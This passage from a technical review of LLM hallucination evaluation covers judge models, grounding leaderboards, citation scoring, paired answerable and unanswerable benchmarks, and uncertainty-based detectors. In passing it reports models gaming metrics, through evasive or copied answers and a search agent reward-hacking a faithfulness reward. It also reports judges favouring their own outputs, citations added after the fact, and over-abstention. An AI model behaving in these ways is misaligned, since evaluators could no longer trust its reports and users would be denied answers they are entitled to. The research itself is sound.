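The critical studies also contain evidence in favour of strong judge models. GPT-4 had the best average agreement with people in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. On two of the ordinary sets of summaries in the table above, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy above 80%.

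Human-labelled examples can improve a judge considerably. In FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues showed the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and comments, before it graded the tenth. On FaithBench, this raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best prompt that had no examples. The judge caught 81% of the unwanted hallucinations and flagged 13% of the consistent summaries, which is close to the 80% and 10% in the worked example. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but it can't check an answer about a new document, because nobody has labelled any answers about that document.

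Agreement between judges is also evidence that a verdict is correct. GauntletScore accepts a claim without using its third model if the first two both have high confidence that the source supports it. This happened for 5,911 of the 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact, and human annotators had labeled 98.7% of those claims as supported. Most of the difficult claims are among the remaining four fifths.

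The main weakness of judge models is that their own knowledge can influence their judgments. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles in which a true statement had been replaced with a false one. It should have preferred summaries that repeated the false statement, since the article supported them. It preferred the true but unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with an error rate of 0.2% for unaltered articles. The effect on direct comparisons was modest, but the difference between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also shrank.

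Qi and colleagues report less favourable results from a test in which they added true and false information to news summaries. GPT-4o had to classify each summary as having no addition, a true addition or a false one. Its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, and retrieving evidence raised it only to 0.50. This task is harder than checking faithfulness, which does not require telling true additions from false ones, so the low score does not mean that GPT-4o is nearly useless as a verifier.

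### The FACTS Grounding leaderboard

FACTS Grounding, from Google, applies judge models to long answers. Jacovi and colleagues collected 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer using only that document. They keep 859 private so that developers can't train on them. A response counts as accurate only if a judge finds no unsupported claim in it.

The first version used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged their scores, which differed a great deal. On the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses scored 90.2% when it judged them itself, 83.6% with Claude as the judge and 76.0% with GPT-4o. Judges also favoured their own responses, by 3.23% on average. Using several judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

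A model could get a high score by writing very little. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The judges therefore also decide whether each response meets the request, and evasive replies count as inaccurate. In the first version, a reply was marked inaccurate for this reason only if all three judges agreed that it was evasive. The rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

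Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The last three scores are too close to rank, and two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were also the judges.

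Cheng and colleagues compared both judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human labels on 320 responses. Based on the reported precision and recall, GPT-5 caught 68% of the inaccurate responses and wrongly rejected 27% of the accurate ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and wrongly rejected 17%. If these rates applied to every model, a model that was always accurate would score about 78% and one that was never accurate about 42%, so a true difference of 10 points between models would appear as less than 4.

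But two models, o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%), scored below that supposed minimum. Evasive replies may explain part of this. Otherwise the judges must be harsher on some models than on others, and no single correction can recover the true scores. The human sample was also small, with only 68 inaccurate responses.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard, which dates from 2023, has each model summarize short passages (median length 217 words) from sources such as CNN and Wikipedia, according to Tamber and colleagues. HHEM then classifies whether each summary contains a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. This rate measures faithfulness per summary, so it isn't comparable with a rate per claim. The leaderboard counts any response of five words or fewer as a refusal and reports refusals separately.

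A model can do well on such a test by copying from the source, because copied text is always faithful and verifiers are most likely to accept wording that matches the source. A copied sentence is also long enough not to count as a refusal. FACTS Grounding makes copying harder, because an irrelevant excerpt would not meet the request, but a model that copied the right paragraph could still pass. A model that explains the same paragraph in its own words is more likely to be wrongly marked unfaithful.

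Hobbs and Hinson quote Vectara's results as they stood on 22 October 2026. The latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7.0%.

These figures could mean that newer models add more unsupported material to their summaries, or they could reflect a change in style. Longer summaries contain more claims that a verifier could wrongly flag, and freer wording makes it more likely to flag each one. If a verifier wrongly flagged 1% of supported claims, it would fail 5% of fully supported summaries with five claims and 18% of those with twenty. Human labels for a sample of summaries from an old model and a new one would help separate the two explanations.

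## Citations and whether the answer relied on the source

Many systems cite a specific passage for each sentence, so readers have less text to check. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores these citations automatically. It divides the source material into 100-word passages and lets a model cite up to three of them per sentence.

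### Citation recall and precision

ALCE uses an entailment model as its verifier and computes two scores:

- *Citation recall* is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not *irrelevant*. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

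Suppose the three Lou Seal triples are passages. Passage A gives the Giants' mascot, B their 2010 title and C their 2012 title. A model writes: "The team whose mascot is Lou Seal won the World Series in 2010 (A, B). It won again in 2014 (C)."

A and B support the first sentence only together, so both citations count as precise. C does not mention 2014, so the second sentence's recall and its citation's precision are both 0. The answer's recall is 1/2 and its precision is 2/3. Some papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine recall and precision into citation F1, which is 0.57 here.

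The table changes only the citations on the first sentence. D is an extra passage stating outright that Lou Seal's team won in 2010.

| Citations on the first sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, B, D | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Extra citations can't lower recall unless they cause the verifier to make a mistake, so a model can improve its recall by citing several passages when it's unclear which one is needed. Precision is meant to discourage this. But the rule has a flaw, shown in the last row, where adding D, the best evidence, makes A and B count as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule handles partial support badly. They did not want to penalize all redundancy, because readers may want several sources for a critical claim, so the rule accepts both passages when each supports the sentence alone.

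Neither score accounts for which claims matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months". A system can raise its average by citing sources for things the user already said.

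Choosing answers by their citation score also inflates that score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. In a human-graded sample from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, citation recall rose by 8.6 points as measured by ALCE but by only 4.6 points as measured by the human graders.

### Citations added after the answer

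A system can also write its answer first and look for citations later. In one of ALCE's experiments, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a search program then attached the best match for each sentence from 100 retrieved passages. On ASQA, correctness was 38.3%, close to the 40.4% ChatGPT scored when it read five passages first, but citation recall was 26.7% compared with 73.6%. Many of the answers written from memory were right but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the program to find support.

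The low score in ALCE's experiment probably came from writing the answers without the passages, or from the crude matching, rather than from adding the citations late, so it does not show that ALCE detects late citations. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) took answers that Llama 3.1 70B had written with the passages in view, removed the citations, and had a much smaller model add new ones. Citation F1 was 59.8, compared with 59.7 for Llama's own citations. Precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9, and recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8.

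### Support and reliance

A citation can be taken in two ways. It may mean that the passage supports the sentence, or that the model used the passage to produce it. ALCE measures only support. Wallat and colleagues argue that a trustworthy citation needs both, and they reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for citations that have both. (Support alone is what "faithfulness" means elsewhere in this reference.)

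*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* treats a citation as an explanation of where a claim came from. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. It may have taken the fact from the passage, or it may have remembered the fact and then looked for a passage that agreed, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*. The text is identical in both cases, so comparing the sentence with the passage cannot distinguish them. Evaluators therefore have to test how the model produced the answer, for example by adding an irrelevant document and checking that the citations stay the same if the answer does.

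They ran this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere trained to answer with citations:

1. The model answered real search queries from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited passages for short phrases, such as "Carl Weathers" for the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. The researchers pasted a cited phrase onto the end of another passage. In one case, "Carl Weathers" ended a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
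3. The model answered again, and they counted how often it cited the altered passage for that phrase. They discarded cases in which the phrase was missing from the new answer.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases kept | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

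The paper summarizes this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in the most favourable condition, not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

An altered passage that is already on the right topic might also provide real evidence. The 2025 paper checks for this, which the 2024 version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, did not. When the model received only the altered passage, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 37% when it received only one of the passages it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim. The evidence for "most" is fairly weak, since the model reproduced the phrase about half as often from altered passages as from those it had originally cited.

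The experiment also does not fully support the argument. Nixon's speech does not support a claim about the cast of *Rocky*, so citing it would lower ALCE's precision score. The experiment shows that Command R+ sometimes cites by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The word matching is unsurprising, because the model's standard prompt has it write the answer without citations and then again with them. In the *Rocky* example, the model also cited two of the original passages and may have read the actor's name there.

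Whether the model relied on the source may not matter to someone who only wants to check a claim. A cited passage stating that Berlin is the capital confirms the claim whether the model read the passage or remembered the fact. People also often write a sentence from memory and find the reference later. Wallat and colleagues reply that legal and medical documents can be too complex to check easily, so users need to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which makes sense only if the answer came from them. Readers may also not check at all. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which citations increased trust even when they were chosen at random, although participants who opened them reported less trust.

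The objection seems right for a single claim that the reader checks. When readers don't check citations, it is more important to measure support well, since random citations fail on support too. Reliance matters more to whoever runs the system, because correcting a document won't change answers that came from the model's memory. A model that answers from memory may also cite the one passage that agrees with its answer and leave out another that disagrees, and ALCE would give that citation a full score.

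When a model states a fact from memory, Wallat and colleagues want it to omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. ALCE penalizes that omission, because it gives any sentence without a citation a citation recall of 0.

### Changing the source

If the facts in its source change, a model that relies on them should change its answer to the Lou Seal question accordingly:

| Change to the source | Expected answer |
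|---|---|
| None | "2010 and 2012" |
| Remove both titles | "Unknown" |
| Add a document that gives 2011 instead of 2010 | "Conflict" |
| Replace 2010 with 2011 | "2011 and 2012" |

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built about 4,900 test items from the last three kinds of change. For 2,400 *unanswerable* items, a language model rewrote a passage to remove the answer. For 1,500 *inconsistent* items, it wrote a second version of the passage supporting a different answer, and the tested models received both versions. For 1,000 *counterfactual* items, it wrote passages supporting a false answer to a school science question, for example that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. The prompt told models to use only the supplied information and specified when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

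The 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly in different ways. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages, but when the passages lacked the answer, it declined to answer only 7.4% of the time. On average, the GPT-4 models recognized contradictions in 89% of cases and the Phi-3 models in 6%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a source, but when given a source with a false answer, it gave that answer in only 47.5% of cases. People scored about 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough.

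Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on questions with ordinary, consistent sources fell from 90% to 85% when Ming and colleagues added the instruction to look for conflicts.

A model that always declined would get full marks on the unanswerable items, so these need to be paired with answerable versions of the same questions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, did this in PFaithBench. Each question comes with one source that contains the key evidence and another that differs only in lacking it. Their main measures are:

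- *Over-answering*: the share of questions that the model answers when the evidence is missing.
- *Over-abstention*: the share that it declines when the evidence is present.
- *Leakage*: the share for which it gives the reference answer when the evidence is missing.
- *Strict paired accuracy*: the share that it both answers correctly with the evidence and declines without it.

They tested 39 models, all with downloadable weights. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four parts, in percent.

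| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |

Olmo had the lowest over-answering rate of all 39 models, but only because it declined so often. Qwen3.5 9B had the highest paired accuracy but failed on more than a third of the pairs.

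Reasoning before answering increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 Qwen models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested both with and without it. Ming's group had found that step-by-step explanations improved results on unanswerable questions, but their prompt had models answer before explaining, so the two findings may not conflict.

Leakage is an imperfect measure of memory, since it counts lucky guesses and misses wrong answers that came from memory. Removing a passage to see whether the answer changes can also miss reliance. If two passages give the 2010 title and the model used one, deleting that passage leaves the answer unchanged because the model can still use the other.

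### When the source is false

In the last row of the Lou Seal table, the expected answer is faithful but untrue, like 2001 in the example about Google's founding. No answer can be both faithful and true here, so whoever designs a benchmark has to choose which kind of answer to count as correct.

FaithEval and *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it, both count the source's false answer as correct. ConFiQA, introduced in *Context-DPO* (2024), also measures how well models follow altered facts. It replaces one or more entities in chains of triples about well-known subjects and turns the result into text.

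Unlike FaithEval, ClashEval treats following a false source as an error. Dell'Oro's *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* describes its two error rates. *Context bias* is the share of questions a model gets wrong when given a false source, among those it answers correctly without one. *Prior bias* is the share it gets wrong when given a correct source, among those it answers wrongly without one. GPT-4o had a context bias of 31.3% and a prior bias of 4.1%. A model with a context bias of zero would be ideal by ClashEval's standard, but it would fail every FaithEval science question it knew the answer to, because it would reject the source's false answer.

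*Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal and other professional work, avoids the problem by using only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks. Those tasks have an answer that is both faithful and honest, so this seems a sensible choice for a developer who wants one score. But it doesn't test what the model does when its only document is wrong.

The choice between factuality and faithfulness to context matters because training can improve one at the expense of the other. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, report that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to their context. Faithfulness matters more when a company's private documents override public knowledge, while factuality matters more when a system searches the open web and may retrieve false pages.

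Results also depend on how absurd the false fact is. ClashEval found that models followed the source less often as the alterations became more extreme, and Dell'Oro found the same after altering the answers in WebQSP's knowledge graph. FaithEval's example of magnetic wood is near the extreme end, so GPT-4o's score of 47.5% probably understates how often it would follow a plausible error, such as the year 2011 instead of 2010.

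### Scoring the steps of a search agent

A *search agent* is a language model that searches repeatedly before it answers. It writes some reasoning and a query, receives documents, reasons again, and either searches further or answers. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three transitions in this record:

- *Think–search*: whether the query follows from the reasoning before it.
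- *Information–think*: whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved documents and is consistent with them. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides.
- *Think–answer*: whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer. The main version only checks that the answer's text appears there.

The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter agents trained mainly to match the reference answer. They were tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

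| Agent | Exact match | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Search-R1 and DeSA are within a point of each other on exact match, but Search-R1's reasoning used the documents properly more than three times as often as DeSA's. Think–search scores were higher for Search-R1, at 0.817, so its queries were less of a problem than its use of the results.

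A low information–think score doesn't prove that an agent ignored its documents. The format-rewarded version of Search-R1 often went straight to the next query without discussing what it had found, but it answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 18.3% for a baseline that answered directly. Training may explain part of that difference, but the agent probably also used documents that it never discussed. The measure therefore assesses the written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced the answer. The think–answer score also depends on the verifier. Search-R1's score falls from 0.774 to 0.461 when an entailment model replaces the text search.

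Zhou, Feng and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a small additional reward for information–think faithfulness. To keep the cost down, they computed the reward with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Claude's verdicts. Across seven sets of questions, information–think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match from 0.431 to 0.447. The same model graded the final result, so some of the faithfulness gain may come from Search-R1 learning to produce output that this model rates as faithful. The same concern applies to the answers that Gao's group selected by citation recall. However, the grading model's verdicts matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples.

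When the faithfulness reward applied from the start of training, information–think reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. Zhou, Feng and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they got the better exact-match result by rewarding only correct answers at first and phasing in the faithfulness reward later. However, 0.433 is no worse than the original agent's score, and lower accuracy alone can't show whether the extra faithfulness was fake. People would have to grade the reasoning from both versions to find out.

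## Scores that use the model's own uncertainty

Every measure so far compares an answer with a reference answer or a source. Uncertainty scores need neither, because they estimate the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities or from further answers to the same question. The assumption is that a model will state a fact every time if it has learned it, and will give different answers on different attempts if it has not.

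### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

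With ten answers, the result is 0 if they all mean the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all mean different things.

Suppose a model answers the Lou Seal question ten times. Five replies each list 2010, 2012 and 2014, three list 2010 and 2012, and two list 2011 and 2010. Replies in the first group entail those in the second, but not the reverse, so the two groups stay separate. The entropy over the three groups is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. If no two replies had the same wording, the entropy over exact strings would be 2.30, the same as if all ten gave different answers.

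Counting the replies in each group requires only their text. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the probabilities are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" and 0.1 for "London". Grouping the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

The entropy depends only on variation, as other sets of ten replies show:

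| Ten replies | Entropy | Faithful to the triples | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2010 and 2012", ten times | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| "2010, 2012 and 2014", ten times | 0 | No | Yes |
| "2011 and 2010", ten times | 0 | No | No |
| Five of the first and five of the second | 0.69 | Half of them | Yes |

If a score measures only how much a model's answers vary, a model that repeats the same error ten times gets the best possible score, while one that alternates between two true answers looks uncertain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore limit their claim to *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They state that the method doesn't help with errors a model has learned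 and repeats consistently.

### SelfCheckGPT and perplexity

Semantic entropy gives one score per question. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a particular answer by comparing it with *N* further answers from the same model. In the most accurate version, a language model checks whether each further answer supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A version that needs less compute averages the probability of contradiction from an entailment classifier.

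With the first set of ten replies above and a perfect checker, "2010 and 2012" scores 0.2, because eight replies support it. "2010, 2012 and 2014" scores 0.5, and "2011 and 2010" scores 0.8. The faithful answer gets the best score here only because more of the replies support it than support the other answers. If all ten replies had been "2011 and 2010", that answer would score 0 and "2010 and 2012" would score 1.

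Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with 20 further samples for each. People judged 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. Passage scores from the best version correlated at 0.78 with the human scores, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's average token log-probability.

*Perplexity* is a rescaled form of that average and requires only one answer. For *J* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_J, it is

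exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_J) / *J*)

Token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a perplexity of 1.67. The model would often replace a low-probability token on another attempt, so perplexity indirectly reflects how much samples would differ. Perplexity also rises when the model is unsure only about wording, for example between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital".

### AUROC and the labels behind it

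Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses AUROC as its main metric.

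Suppose five answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third are hallucinated. Of the six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated answer has the higher score in five, so AUROC is 0.83. If a grader wrongly labels the second answer as hallucinated too, AUROC rises to 1. If the grader wrongly labels the last answer instead, it falls to 0.5. Bad labels can therefore make a detector look better when the grader and the detector make the same mistakes.

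The labels used to test a detector also determine what its results measure. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions without giving them the source passages. GPT-4 labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, so the results measure how well each method detects incorrect answers rather than unfaithful ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

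### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly repeated errors affect such detectors. They sampled 15 further answers to each question and called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

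The second result is partly due to how Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors, because they used the same kind of entailment test that semantic entropy uses to group answers. But scores based on token probabilities also did worse on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The share of errors that these scores miss therefore grows with model size.

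A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding a second model's internal states to a trained detector raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, but the detector then no longer uses only the answering model's own uncertainty.

In long answers, one error can also make the next look more certain. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. These later claims were almost four times as common as first ones overall, but only about twice as common in the largest of the four models tested, which had 8 billion parameters. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic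 entropy separates them from supported ones.

### *The Illusion of Progress*

Many studies of detectors have labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap and takes account of order, was below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the effect of this choice on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered them without source passages. The study computed each detector's AUROC with the ROUGE labels and again with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer against the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

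To find out which labels were better, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The figures are consistent with a sample in which people found 70 hallucinations and each method caught 67 of them. The judge would also have flagged 24 acceptable answers, and ROUGE would have flagged 100. If these counts are right, the "agreement" column reports Cohen's kappa, and the judge matched the human verdict on 86.5% of answers and ROUGE on 48.5%.

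This table shows that ROUGE caught nearly all hallucinations but raised many false alarms. The paper's discussion of the table contradicts this, describing ROUGE as having high precision but missing hallucinations. The abstract describes ROUGE correctly.

The sample is not typical either. According to the appendix, the researchers chose answers because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them. The two methods must have agreed on some answers, since they must have caught at least 64 of the same hallucinations, but a sample selected this way still can't show how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

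Most of the correct answers that ROUGE labels as hallucinations are long. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813". The reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has twelve words, and only one matches, so its ROUGE-L score is 2/13 = 0.15 and it counts as a hallucination. When the reference is one word, any answer of six or more words scores below the 0.3 threshold. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% with ROUGE labels and 39.0% with the judge's labels.

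The table shows AUROC averaged over the three sets of questions. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure the spread of a model's internal states.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
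| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's headline result is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. That figure is misleading, because the paper divides the difference by the lower score. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The effect is still large, since chance is 0.5 and perplexity therefore lost 76% of its advantage over guessing. This is also the most extreme case, and with Llama, perplexity did slightly better on average under the judge's labels.

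With ROUGE labels, answer length was a better detector than any of the six methods, because those labels depend on length. With the judge's labels, the AUROC of answer length fell to about 0.64, but it still beat three of the six methods for Llama and four for Mistral, because longer answers were wrong more often.

These results are for prompts without worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. Any new detector should therefore have to outperform average answer length.

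Semantic entropy was comparatively stable, rising slightly for Llama and falling by 0.07 for Mistral. It was also the best detector for both models under the judge's labels in the table. The paper reports a larger fall for Mistral in the area under the precision–recall curve, from 0.909 to 0.685. But that measure depends on how common hallucinations are. On NQ-Open, the new labels cut the share of hallucinations from 92% to 61%, so some decline was likely even if the detector ranked answers just as well as before.

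### Replies and detectors from 2026

Some researchers still use the labels that the paper criticized. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.3. The criticism doesn't apply to the main results of Farquhar and colleagues, which are based on GPT-4's labels.

When a judge model replaces ROUGE, the results may depend on which judge is used. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores and repeated the labelling with a second judge. The second judge found fewer hallucinations in long answers, but the comparison between scores hardly changed.

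In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) identified another source of inflated AUROC. In four of the six test sets they examined, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. On one of these sets, HaluEval, their control reached an AUROC of 0.98 by comparing only the wording of the two answers, without using a model. The AUROC of their own detector, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when the model wrote its answers freely.

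DRIFT and an older method, SAPLMA, are classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Each scored 0.91 on HaluBench, whose prompts do not contain both answers, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. But the wording control scored 0.77, so wording may explain part of the classifiers' success.

Other recent work reduces the need for repeated sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tests GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and reports an AUROC of 0.84 both for semantic entropy and for the average token entropy of a single answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the average and maximum token entropy of one answer in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. Across eight question sets,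 they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need many samples. Repeated sampling may therefore often be unnecessary for short answers.

### When uncertainty can stand in for faithfulness

Most of these tests measure whether a detector finds incorrect answers. Agnimo and colleagues also tested faithfulness, using the human labels in RAGTruth. Every family of scores did better than chance on short questions that the models answered from memory, but the average for each family was close to 0.5 on RAGTruth.

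There were exceptions on RAGTruth, but they did not carry over between models. Two scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 on Mistral's answers, even among answers of similar length, but were near or below chance for both Llama 2 models. For Llama 2 13B, answer length was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest fifth. All three were small models from 2023, so larger ones might behave differently.

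Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report near-chance results on RAGTruth, with every method scoring between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 is for a classifier that uses the variation in internal states across ten samples. They ran these tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than RAGTruth and did not write its labelled answers, so weak results there are little evidence of how well a model's uncertainty reveals its own unfaithful answers.

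Uncertainty scores should be weak measures of faithfulness when a model has strong prior knowledge of the subject. A model that is confident the Giants won in 2014 may add that year every time, with low uncertainty, even if the triple is missing from the source. Uncertainty should be a better guide when the model can only get the answer from the source, as with a company's private records. If the records don't contain the answer, the model has to guess, and its guesses are likely to vary. Even then, the scores would miss a consistent misreading of the source.

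An uncertainty score is therefore a fair substitute for a faithfulness measure only if the model has little relevant knowledge of its own, its errors tend to vary, and the score beats answer length on a human-labelled sample from the same task. Otherwise, it is better used to choose which answers to check first, and answers with low scores should still be checked.

If the source is available, comparing the answer with it is usually better than relying on the model's uncertainty. When Manakul and colleagues replaced SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

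## How refusals and wrong answers are counted

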